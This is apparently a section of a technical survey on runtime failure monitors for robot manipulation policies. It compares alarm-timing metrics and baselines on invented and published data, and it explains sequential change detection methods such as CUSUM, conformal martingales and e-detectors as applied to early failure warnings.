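A task-only baseline scores each attempt by its task's past failure rate, without using any observations from the attempt. If one task fails 80% of the time and another 20%, with equally many attempts at each, this baseline would have an AUROC of 0.80, higher than the 0.764 in *AEGIS*. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task removes this advantage.

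Comparison with a baseline that reads only the instruction is especially important when the monitor also receives the instruction, as in *ActProbe* (2026), which combines action signals with a representation of the task. *ActProbe* reports a 9% lead in early-detection AUROC on new tasks and alarms that come before failures become visible. The baseline would show how much of this performance comes from the robot's actions. When Podolinsky and colleagues retrained the monitor and scored it against labeled failure onsets, its early-detection area on new tasks was between 13.6 and 30.1, often close to what random alarms would achieve.

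How the data are divided matters as much as the baselines. Neighboring steps of a rollout are almost identical, so each rollout must go entirely into either the training or the test data. Separating rollouts is not enough if a second run repeats the same starting state, as in Mahato and Ren's experiment. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained their monitor on nine tasks from 12 of 20 starting states, then tested it on the other eight states and on a tenth task.

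Holding out whole tasks can change which monitor looks best. Podolinsky and colleagues tested nine monitors, including a simple one that compared the policy's internal features with those from past failures and successes. On new attempts at familiar tasks, this monitor had the highest early-detection area, at 71.2. On tasks that required a new skill, its score fell to 15.9, the second lowest, and VLA-TuG ranked first with 39.0, down from 67.8.

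## Measuring how early the alarms come

The ranking of monitors also depends on how researchers score an early alarm. Papers use at least half a dozen measures, and a useless monitor can rank first on some of them. A small invented dataset makes the differences easy to check by hand.

### Ten rollouts and three monitors

A robot makes ten attempts at a task with a time limit of 100 steps. Five attempts fail and run to step 100, and five succeed at step 60. A moderately good monitor runs during all ten. Its score stays at 0 for a while, then jumps to a peak and remains there.

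| Rollout | Failure onset | Step of the jump | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Failure 2 | 30 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Failure 3 | 50 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Failure 4 | 60 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Failure 5 | 80 | 90 | 0.30 |

In the five successes, the score jumps at step 30 to 0.65, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, this moderate monitor raises an alarm in one of the five successes and in four of the five failures, twice before onset and twice after it.

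Two extreme monitors serve as comparisons. The instant monitor gives every rollout the same high score from step 0, so it interrupts every rollout immediately. The last-step monitor keeps its score at 0 until step 100, then raises an alarm in every failed rollout and in no successful one, but by then the rollout's time has run out.

### AUROC and the length of a rollout

The most common measure is AUROC over whole rollouts. With M for the highest score in a rollout, it is:

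AUROC = Pr(M_failure > M_success) + ½ Pr(M_failure = M_success)

The moderate monitor ranks the failure higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives a score of 0.84. The last-step monitor scores 1.00 because the formula does not include time. Balanced accuracy does not include time either. It is the average of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses it when the test set has unequal numbers of failures and successes.

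AUROC can also be high for a monitor that uses no information about the robot's behavior. In the data of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, where every failure was a timeout, a score that only counted elapsed action chunks reached 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and on three sets of held-out tasks. They also scored a different monitor, which counts the chunks since the gripper last moved appreciably, on an early window set separately for each task. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

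*ActProbe* also reports an AUROC based on the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. In one set of tests on new tasks, with OpenVLA and with GR00T, the same monitor scored about 0.99 over whole rollouts and 0.73 over the first quarter. The early figure is much more informative, but it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake. A quarter of a 60-second attempt on LIBERO-X is 15 seconds, but robots that went for the wrong object there did so at 5.8 seconds on average.

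### Average alarm time

Römer and colleagues report a normalized alarm time, the step of the first alarm divided by the maximum rollout length, averaged over the failures that the monitor caught. For the moderate monitor, the average is (10 + 40 + 40 + 70) / 4 = 40 steps, or 0.40 when normalized. The instant monitor's average is 0, the best possible value.

Averaging only over detected failures can make a monitor look faster when it misses more of them. If the moderate monitor's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.85, only the alarm in Failure 1 remains. The average improves from 0.40 to 0.10, although no alarm comes earlier and the monitor now misses four of the five failures. This happens whenever hard-to-detect failures also produce late alarms, because a stricter threshold removes those alarms first. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on failure alerts in dialogues and language-model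 agents, notes this bias in its own earliness measure and therefore also plots earliness against the share of failures caught.

Römer and colleagues put the alarm time in brackets if the monitor catches fewer than 40% of failures or if fewer than 40% of successes pass without an alarm. This rule would bracket the alarm time at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.70, where the monitor catches three failures instead of four and its average alarm time improves from 0.40 to 0.30.

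A better remedy is to give missed failures a detection time too. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) counts a miss as 1, assuming that the robot can recognize a failure automatically when time runs out. The moderate monitor's average is then 0.52 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.82 at 0.85, so the average gets worse when the monitor misses more failures, as it should.

A separate problem with dividing by the maximum length is that the same fraction represents different amounts of time in different tasks. An alarm time of 0.30 is 18 seconds on LIBERO-X, which has a 60-second limit, and about 8 seconds on LIBERO-10, which has a limit of about 26 seconds. Doubling the time limit would halve the normalized alarm time of every detected failure, even if the monitor stayed the same.

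Even within one benchmark, the fraction is a poor measure of how much warning an alarm gives. On LIBERO-X, an alarm at 0.20 comes at 12 seconds, about 6 seconds after the average wrong-object mistake and 10 seconds before the average poor placement.

### Combining accuracy and alarm time

Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor can get a perfect alarm time by flagging everything at the first step, and will probably get high accuracy by waiting until the last step. Their timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) is meant to keep either strategy from scoring well. It is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure counts as 1 minus its normalized alarm time instead of 1.

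TWA = ½ × (average credit over all failures + share of successes without an alarm)

A missed failure earns 0. The three monitors score as follows:

- Instant: ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50
- Last-step: ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50
- Moderate: ½ × (0.48 + 0.80) = 0.64

The moderate monitor's 0.48 is the average of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. This monitor has the highest TWA, but the other two tie even though one stops every attempt and the other never gives a warning. A single number can hide that difference. This can happen with real monitors too. On a chair-pushing task, one baseline that Römer and colleagues tested had an alarm time of 0.00 and a TWA of 0.50.

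TWA also fixes how much false alarms count relative to early detection. Raising every alarm earlier by a tenth of the time limit improves the score exactly as much as avoiding false alarms in a tenth of successful runs. In one comparison by Römer and colleagues, a version of their monitor with false alarms in 35% of successful runs therefore scored 0.65, ahead of a version with 16% that scored 0.62. Many users would prefer the second version, depending on how much harm an interruption does, which a later section works out.

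Seligmann and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold. Their measure, AUCPDT, is the area under the curve of penalized detection time, plotted against precision. Precision here is the share of alarmed rollouts that really fail. The calculation has three steps:

1. At every possible threshold, compute the precision P and the average alarm time PDT over all failures, with misses counted as 1.
2. Discard any threshold if another is at least as good on both and better on one.
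3. Sort the rest by precision and add up (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) × PDTₖ, from a precision equal to the failure rate up to a precision of 1.

A lower result is better. The sum starts at the failure rate because flagging everything at step 0 already achieves that precision. Each strip uses the alarm time at its higher-precision end, so the area uses only results that a measured threshold achieves.

The moderate monitor has four remaining thresholds, with precisions of 0.50, 0.625, 0.80 and 1.00 and alarm times of 0, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58. The area is 0.125 × 0.50 + 0.175 × 0.52 + 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.27. Both extreme monitors score 0.50, the worst possible score here.

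AUCPDT separates accuracy from speed. On LIBERO-Plus with the policy X-VLA, the disagreement score STAC was more accurate but slower than Seligmann and colleagues' monitor. STAC had an almost perfect precision-recall area of 1.00 and an AUCPDT of 0.31, compared with 0.94 and 0.18 for the monitor. AUCPDT also needs no onset labels, which Seligmann and colleagues consider costly to produce and arbitrary when a policy can retry. This is an advantage because little is known about whether annotators agree. But AUCPDT can't distinguish predicting a mistake from detecting it quickly afterward.

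The scale of AUCPDT also depends on the failure rate. The worst possible score is 1 minus that rate, so it is 0.20 on a dataset where 80% of attempts fail and 0.80 on one where 20% fail. A score of 0.18 would be close to the worst possible on the first dataset but very good on the second. AUCPDT can therefore be used to compare monitors on the same rollouts, but not across policies or benchmarks.

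*ActProbe* reports a different area, the hypervolume. It plots F1, which combines precision and recall, against normalized alarm time for a range of thresholds, and measures the area that the curve dominates. This measure can rank the instant monitor above the moderate one. The instant monitor flags every attempt at time 0, so when half of all attempts fail, its F1 and hypervolume are both 0.67. The moderate monitor's hypervolume is 0.63 if the alarm times leave out missed failures, or 0.40 if they count each miss as an alarm time of 1.

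### Measures that use the failure onset

*FailureSpot* scores individual steps. Its step-level balanced accuracy is:

½ × (share of failing steps flagged + share of normal steps not flagged)

A monitor loses credit here for raising an alarm before a mistake, and long failures dominate the score. Failure 5 is one of five failures, but it contributes only 21 of the 265 failing steps because it begins at step 80. The moderate monitor misses it completely and still scores 0.88.

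Scoring steps instead of rollouts can reverse a ranking. In the *FailureSpot* tests on new tasks with π0, *ActProbe* had an AUROC of 0.70 at telling failed rollouts from successful ones, slightly above SAFE-MLP's 0.68. It had an AUROC of 0.55 at telling failing steps from normal ones, far below SAFE-MLP's 0.77.

*FailureSpot* shows timing by plotting this accuracy at 15 levels of α against the average alarm time on failed rollouts, with a single line at the average onset. At the most accurate level, the average alarm comes before that line. But the average can be early even when many of the alarms are late. In the invented data, the average onset is step 48, and the moderate monitor's average alarm, over the failures it detects, is step 40. The monitor therefore appears to give eight steps of warning, but two of its four alarms came ten steps too late and it missed Failure 5. Missing Failure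 5 makes the warning look longer, because that failure's late onset raises the average onset without adding a late alarm to the average alarm time.

The early detection rate used by Podolinsky and colleagues avoids this by comparing each alarm with the onset in the same rollout. At a threshold h, it is:

EDR(h) = (failures with a first alarm at or before onset) / (all failures)

A missed failure counts in the same way as a late alarm. The rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since the instant monitor reaches 100%. The early-detection area in the earlier tables therefore averages it over false-alarm rates (FPR) up to 40%:

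early-detection area = (1 / 0.4) × ∫ EDR d(FPR), for FPR from 0 to 0.4

Podolinsky and colleagues stop at a false-alarm rate of 40% because they consider a monitor with more false alarms impractical. The moderate monitor scores 40 because it detects two of the five failures early at every false-alarm rate in this range.

Of the single-number measures here, this comes closest to what a user wants to know. However, it gives an alarm one step before the mistake the same credit as one ten seconds before, and it gives no credit to an alarm one step after, even if the robot could still recover. The area also gives every false-alarm rate equal weight. Another monitor that detects no failures early at false-alarm rates below 20%, and 80% of them at higher rates, would also score 40, but it would be useless to anyone who can accept a false-alarm rate of only 10%.

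Low false-alarm rates are also the hardest to measure. On the real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration in each run, so every monitor's curve began at a false-alarm rate of about 8%. They describe the areas under the curves as noisy.

The table gives the results for all three monitors, using a threshold of 0.50 for the moderate one where a measure needs a threshold.

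| Measure | Better when | Instant | Last-step | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole rollouts | higher | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Alarm time, detected failures only | lower | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Alarm time, misses counted as 1 | lower | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Timestep-wise accuracy | higher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| AUCPDT | lower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Step-level balanced accuracy | higher | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
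| Early detection rate (false-alarm rate) | higher | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 40% (20%) |
| Early-detection area up to 40% | higher | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The last-step monitor scores best on AUROC, and the instant monitor scores best on alarm time and on the early detection rate when false alarms are ignored. The extreme monitors have an early-detection area of 20 if the curve is a straight line from no alarms to alarms on every attempt. A monitor could reach any point on that line by stopping a random share of attempts at the start.

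### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Almost any monitor raises earlier alarms when its threshold is lower, so alarm times can be compared fairly only if the monitors interrupt successes equally often. Setting the same α for each does not ensure this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the thresholds of several monitors for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. On new data, the rate was 2.3% for one based on disagreement among sampled actions, 7.25% for the one that counts chunks without movement, and 26.5% on average for one modeled on *SAFE*. These monitors were not all used on the same policy, but a gap that large could make even a poor monitor's alarms look early.

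The false-alarm rate on the test rollouts is the one that matters. Researchers can choose each monitor's threshold after the test so that all the monitors have the same rate, such as 10%, and then compare their warning times. Because this method uses the test outcomes, it is valid only for comparing the monitors' scores. To know how a monitor will behave in use, a team also needs its results at the threshold set before the test.

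A measured false-alarm rate is uncertain. Five false alarms in 50 successful rollouts give a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, even if the rollouts are independent. Two monitors that both measure 10% may have considerably different true rates, so a small difference in their warning times is weak evidence that one is better.

### What to report

The most useful result is the full distribution of warning time, in seconds, over all failures. Missed failures belong in it as the worst outcome, below even the latest alarm. One way to present it is to state, for several warning times w, the share of all failures in which

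failure onset − alarm time ≥ w.

At w = 0, this is the early detection rate. At w = 2 seconds, it is the share of failures that leave at least two seconds to respond, and a reader whose robot needs that long can use the number directly. For the moderate monitor, the results at three thresholds would be:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Alarm at least 10 steps before onset | Alarm at or before onset | Alarm at any time |
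|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold eventually catches every failure, but the additional alarms all come after onset. For early warning alone, 0.70 is the best of the three thresholds. Choosing by average alarm time, with misses counted as 1, would instead lead to 0.30. AUROC is the same at every threshold, so it can't be used to choose between them. The median warning time is −10 steps at each threshold, so the alarm for a typical failure comes late.

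Papers should also give the number of failures and successes used to compute each row, the rule for marking onset, and the results for random alarms at the same false-alarm rate. If the tasks differ much in length or difficulty, separate results for each task are safer than an average.

Where researchers can restart rollouts in simulation, they should also report the margin to the point of no return:

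margin = last recoverable step − (alarm time + time needed to respond)

A positive margin means the response can begin in time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report a similar difference, between the alarm and the last recoverable checkpoint, but it does not account for the response time. They also give the share of alarms that come at or before that checkpoint, but only among failures with both an alarm and a recoverable checkpoint. For OpenVLA-OFT without the recovery script, that leaves at most 14 of the 66 failures. As with alarm time, excluding the misses can make a monitor look better. It is clearer to count all recoverable failures, treat a miss as too late, and state separately how many failures were never recoverable.

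Shangguan and colleagues count late alarms as false positives rather than missed failures, which can also distort recall. Suppose a monitor gives a timely alarm in six of ten failures, a late alarm in three and no alarm in the last. The usual recall formula leaves out false positives, so it gives 6 / (6 + 1) = 86%, although only 60% of the failures had a timely alarm.

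## Why fewer false alarms mean later alarms

For a given failure score, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Sequential change detection, the branch of statistics for detecting changes in data as it arrives, gives the shortest delay any alarm rule can achieve at a given false-alarm level. This minimum delay depends weakly on the false-alarm level and strongly on how much the score changes when something goes wrong.

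### Fifty chances for a false alarm

As in the earlier 80-call example, small chances of a false alarm add up over a rollout. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the rollout is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. Lowering that to 5% requires a chance of about 0.1% per step, and lowering it to 1% requires about 0.02%.

If normal scores follow a bell curve, the threshold then has to rise from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to 3.1 or 3.5. When a failure raises the score by only one standard deviation, the score will rarely cross that threshold at any single step. The monitor has to combine evidence from several steps, which delays the alarm.

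### Adding up the evidence

The classic way to combine evidence is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which Page published in 1954. It needs two distributions, f₀ for scores in normal operation and f₁ for scores after the change. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] for the new score x. It is positive if x is more likely after the change than before it.
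2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached a chosen level.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the sum of these ratios drifts downward before the change and upward after it. Without the reset, a long normal stretch would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a failure would first have to cancel.

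In the simplest case, normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a score x is then x − 0.5. In this invented example, the change comes after step 4 and the alarm level is 3.

| Step | Score | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
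| 5 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 3.1 (alarm) |

The highest single score here is only 1.9, and a threshold low enough to catch it would give false alarms in about three quarters of normal 50-step rollouts. A CUSUM level of 3 is also too low for most uses, since it gives a false alarm about once every 120 normal steps.

### The shortest possible delay

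That figure of 120 is an average run length, the average number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. It is usually written γ. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed comparing all rules with an average run length of at least γ by their worst-case average delay, which is the average delay for the change time and earlier scores that make it longest. He showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay in the limit of large γ. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure for every γ, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) recounts. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions.

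For large γ, the delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between behavior after the change and behavior before it, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a score after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to language models and explains it intuitively. Each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the rule can stop only once it has accumulated ln γ units.

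For a bell-shaped score whose mean shifts by m standard deviations, D = m²/2. The false-alarm rate per rollout is roughly the number of steps divided by γ, so for 50 steps, a rate of 5% corresponds to γ = 1,000 and 1% to γ = 5,000.

| Shift in the score | D | Delay at 5% | Delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 13.8 steps | 17.0 steps |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.5 steps | 4.3 steps |
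| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 1.5 steps | 1.9 steps |

The formula is rough at these values of γ. A standard correction gives about 10.5 and 13.7 steps for the smallest shift. The stricter rate still adds 3.2 steps, because the added delay equals (ln 5)/D.

Lowering the false-alarm rate can delay an alarm until after the mistake it was meant to predict. Suppose the robot's behavior changes 15 steps before the visible mistake, and the score shifts by one standard deviation. By the simple formula, the alarm comes about one step before the mistake at a 5% false-alarm rate and about two steps after it at 1%.

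Improving the score shortens the delay far more than loosening the threshold does. If a better score doubles D, the delay at 1% halves, from 17.0 steps to 8.5. Loosening the threshold would give the same delay only if γ fell from 5,000 to about 71, and the monitor would then interrupt about half of all successful rollouts.

### Gradual drift and sudden failure

A stall or a slow departure from the task may shift the score only slightly at each step, so a monitor should add up evidence over time. If a monitor with the same γ of 1,000 instead raises an alarm whenever a single score crosses a threshold, it takes 55 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which is longer than the rollout. At γ = 5,000, it takes 180 steps.

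After a shift of three standard deviations, the single-score monitor takes 2.2 steps to detect the change at γ = 1,000 and 3.4 at γ = 5,000. Accumulating scores helps little here because one or two scores already provide enough evidence.

In the LIBERO-X experiments described earlier, where each policy step took 0.4 seconds, the stricter rate would delay detection by about 1.3 seconds for the small shift and 0.14 seconds for the large one. Accepting more false alarms therefore makes detection of a sudden failure almost no faster. Even two steps take 0.8 seconds, about twice as long as an object takes to fall from the gripper to the floor in the earlier example. For gradual drift, a looser threshold makes the alarm usefully earlier, although there is often time to spare anyway.

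A robot can use a fast rule and a slow one together. Seligmann and colleagues' method raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. One score is based on the consistency of successive action chunks and needs smoothing over time. The other is based on the policy's internal features, needs no smoothing, and can detect some failures earlier. Splitting the allowance for false alarms equally between two rules doubles the γ that each one needs. This adds (ln 2)/D to the delay, which is 1.4 steps for the small shift and 0.15 steps for the large one.

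### How well the theory fits robots

A robot's scores are rarely independent. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a second high score adds less evidence than the first. If the correlation between successive scores is 0.5 and halves with each further step between them, each step after a lasting shift provides a third as much evidence as it would with independent scores. The detection delay then rises from 13.8 steps to about 41, most of a 50-step rollout. A monitor that ignores the correlation will seem faster but will give more false alarms than planned, because one chance disturbance raises several scores in a row.

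Designers also don't know in advance how the score will behave after a failure begins. A CUSUM designed for a shift of three standard deviations adds 3x − 4.5 at each step. If the actual shift is only one, it adds −1.5 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero and the monitor will probably miss the failure. The opposite mistake is much less serious, because a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation still detects a shift of three in two or three steps. Without good data on failures, it is safer to design for a small shift.

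Many rollouts are also short compared with these delays. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful rollouts of the policy π0.5 on the LIBERO benchmark lasted 15.5 policy calls on average. Over that length, a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to γ = 310, and the formula gives a delay of 11.5 calls for a one-standard-deviation shift, about three quarters of the average successful rollout.

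Normal scores also vary with the phase of the task. Rao and colleagues found that π0.5's uncertainty often rises near physical contact, for example when the policy has to decide when to close the gripper. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline for normal scores will accumulate evidence of failure during an ordinary grasp. The time-varying threshold in *FailureSpot* is meant to account for such changes, but it depends on elapsed time, and two successful rollouts may reach the grasp at different times.

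Rao and colleagues raise a further objection to thresholds that vary with time. Successful rollouts end early, so the late part of the threshold is calculated only from copies of each rollout's final score. In their LIBERO tests with π0.5, 53% of failed rollouts ran longer than the longest successful rollout in the calibration set.

Much of this can be fixed for false alarms. The conformal rank rule described earlier can set the alarm level from the highest CUSUM total in each of a set of successful rollouts. The false-alarm bound then holds as long as the rollouts are exchangeable, even if scores within a rollout are correlated, skewed or dependent on the phase. But there is no similar fix for the delay. An ordinary grasp that produces a high total raises the alarm level for the whole rollout, and the optimality results no longer apply.

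### A bound per rollout or a bound on run length

The conformal threshold bounds the chance of any false alarm in one rollout, whereas CUSUM theory bounds the average time between false alarms, called the average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that the two goals are incompatible over an endless stream. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 100%, some streams never produce one, so the average run length cannot be finite.

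Because a rollout ends, a monitor can satisfy both kinds of bound within it. The per-rollout bound suits a robot that makes separate attempts and starts each one afresh, while the run-length bound suits one that works continuously. A low false alarm rate can look less impressive when expressed as a run length. For example, at 0.4 seconds per step, γ = 5,000 means a false alarm about every 33 minutes of normal work.

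A monitor can meet a bound on average run length and still interrupt many successful rollouts. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step in half of all rollouts and at step 2,000 in the rest has an average run length of about 1,000 steps, the same as in the 5% example. But it interrupts half of all successful 50-step rollouts.

### Distribution-free versions

CUSUM needs to know how scores behave before and after the change. A conformal test martingale replaces those distributions with ranks and a series of bets:

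1. For each new score, compute a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random.
2. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it at each step by a betting function of the p-value, such as 0.5/√p.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

If the scores are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applies Ville's inequality to this setting, which means the chance that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. With an alarm level of 20, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Unusually high scores give low p-values, which raise the capital quickly. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so two in a row take it from 1 to 25.

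Normal scores usually reduce the capital, which can delay detection. With this betting function, the capital typically shrinks to about 1/16,000 of its starting value over 50 normal steps. A failure that begins after those 50 steps has to supply about four times as much evidence as one that begins when the capital is still 1. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this effect can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time before the change.

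Their solution is to start a new series of bets at every step, so that earlier losses don't offset recent evidence. In one simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this made detection up to about 350 times faster. With scores learned from the data and a fixed set of betting functions, a version that controls run length reaches the same limit, ln γ / D, without knowing either distribution. The result applies to independent observations and to changes that follow a normal period long enough for the method to learn what normal looks like. A 50-step rollout offers little such history. If a robot heads for the wrong object from the first step, that rollout contains no earlier normal behavior for comparison.

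An e-detector, introduced in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), works in a similar way but controls run length directly. In one common construction, the monitor stakes one new unit of money at every step on bets that cannot gain on average while behavior is normal, and tracks its total holdings. After t normal steps it has staked t units, so its average holdings are at most t. If it raises an alarm when its holdings reach b, the average run length is at least b.

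Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector also satisfies a stronger bound:

chance of a false alarm by step t ≤ t/b.

With b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within 50 steps is at most 5%, which rules out monitors like the one that stops half of all rollouts immediately.

When the behavior after the change is unknown, a monitor can divide its stake among several bets, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes. With ten equal shares, the monitor needs at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 extra units of evidence, even if only one bet suits the failure. By the delay formula, this adds about 4.6 steps of delay at D = 0.5 and half a step at D = 4.5.

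Both methods are distribution-free but still rest on assumptions. Conformal test martingales require observations to be exchangeable within the stream, a much stronger assumption than exchangeable rollouts. The steps of a manipulation task come in a meaningful order, since the robot reaches before it grasps. An e-detector requires bets that remain unprofitable throughout normal operation, which are hard to find for a score that rises during every grasp.

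### Use on robots

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) combined conformal martingales with CUSUM in a driving simulator. They found that a martingale computed over successive camera images grew continuously even in normal conditions, because the images were correlated. One of their remedies was to generate several variations of each image and test those instead.

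In tests of an emergency-braking system in increasingly heavy rain, raising the CUSUM alarm threshold from 42 to 49 removed the only two false alarms in 108 normal episodes, but the average delay rose from 17.9 to 19.8 frames, an increase of about 0.1 seconds. A second test used lines painted on the road to mislead a driving policy trained by imitation. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 of these episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. The monitor was detecting unfamiliar images, which is a different task from predicting failure.

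In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) trained a network to predict when a person would judge it unsafe for an off-road robot to continue. They then compared five alarm rules on the same network scores, aiming for ten false alarms per hour with each, or one per 720 frames at two frames per second.

| Alarm rule | Hazards detected, of 142 |
|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 |
| Single-score threshold | 53 |
| Weighted average favoring recent scores | 37 |
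| Sum over a sliding window | 26 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 |

The median CUSUM alarm came 3.7 seconds after the point annotators marked as the start of the danger. Actual false-alarm rates varied between sites, from 7.3 to 12.9 per hour for CUSUM and from 0 to 17.8 per hour for the single-score threshold. This variation is unsurprising because each threshold came from only two minutes of driving, and one false alarm in two minutes is a rate of 30 per hour.

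The conformal martingale used the same betting function as the example above, so its losses during normal driving may explain part of its poor result. Kang and Seo do not claim the classical guarantees for their CUSUM. Its input is a standardized network output rather than a likelihood ratio, and they subtract a fixed allowance of three standard deviations at each frame.

Rao and colleagues used CUSUM on VLAs. Their policies turn random noise into an action chunk in several small steps, and the path tends to bend more when the policy is uncertain, so they use the amount of bending as the failure score. At each policy call, the monitor subtracts the score's normal average and a quarter of a standard deviation from the score, then adds the result to a running total. To set the alarm level for α = 0.10, they take the highest total from each of 50 successful calibration rollouts and use the 46th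 smallest. They estimate the normal average from the same 50 rollouts, so the conformal bound is not exact, although the effect is probably small.

Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, this monitor detected between 40% and 87% of failures, with median alarms 18 to 34 policy calls before the end of the rollout. These figures do not show whether the alarms came before the mistakes. In one example, a pitcher slipped out of the gripper at about call 21, and the CUSUM crossed its alarm level several calls later. In a successful rollout, brief spikes in the score did not trigger an alarm. Rao and colleagues ran every competing score through the same CUSUM, so their results do not show how much the accumulation helped.

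There appears to be no published test of an e-detector, or of a conformal test martingale with its guarantee intact, on a manipulation policy that works from camera images. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), from control theory, is the closest recent work. It uses betting to check whether a mathematical safety certificate still holds while a system runs, and it bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor can bet against the certificate because the certificate specifies how a known quantity should behave on average at every step. A learned manipulation policy usually has no such specification.

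## Adjusting windows and thresholds to shift the balance

Without changing the failure score, a team can adjust how many past scores the monitor uses, how it combines two scores and how it sets the threshold. Römer and colleagues tested all three settings on FIPER, their monitor, which raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain.

### FIPER's scores and tests

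FIPER's observation score is the distance between the outputs of two networks that receive the policy's internal encoding of the camera images. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful rollouts. The outputs nearly match in familiar scenes and differ more in new ones.

The action score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. At each call, the policy produces 30 to 256 action chunks. For each future step, FIPER sorts the planned positions into grid cells and computes their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plans in a cell. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If 32 plans land in 32 different cells, it is 5 bits. The score therefore stays low when the plans split between a few clear options, whereas a simple measure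 of spread would not.

The tests covered three simulated tasks (pushing blocks into boxes of the same color, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two tasks on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real task, both to train the observation network and to set the thresholds. They averaged the results over ten values of α, from 0.01 to 0.10.

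Their averages weight each task equally, so the two real tasks make up two fifths of every average even though they account for only 40 of the 1,540 test rollouts. They also chose each monitor's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, which probably slightly inflates the best results.

### How many past scores to count

A monitor can use only the latest score, the sum of scores in a sliding window of recent calls, or the sum of all scores since the start. A longer window averages out isolated spikes but takes longer to fill with evidence of a failure.

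An invented example shows both effects. Suppose normal scores are independent, and the threshold is the normal average of the window's sum plus three standard deviations of that sum. The table shows how many calls it takes after a lasting change for the average sum to reach the threshold.

| Window | Score rises by 1 standard deviation | Score rises by 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call | never | never |
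| 4 calls | never | 3 calls |
| 9 calls | 9 calls | 5 calls |
| 25 calls | 15 calls | 8 calls |
| 50 calls | 22 calls | 11 calls |

"Never" means that an alarm occurs only if scores are unusually high. The best window is just long enough to detect the smallest change that matters, because a longer one only adds delay.

In the FIPER experiments, longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed the alarms. With a window of one call and a separate threshold at each step, the monitor raised false alarms in most successful rollouts, and its alarms came only slightly earlier than with longer windows. The best window length varied by score, from 1 call for the observation score alone to 45 for the action score alone. The full monitor did best with a window of 25 calls for one score and 50 for the other.

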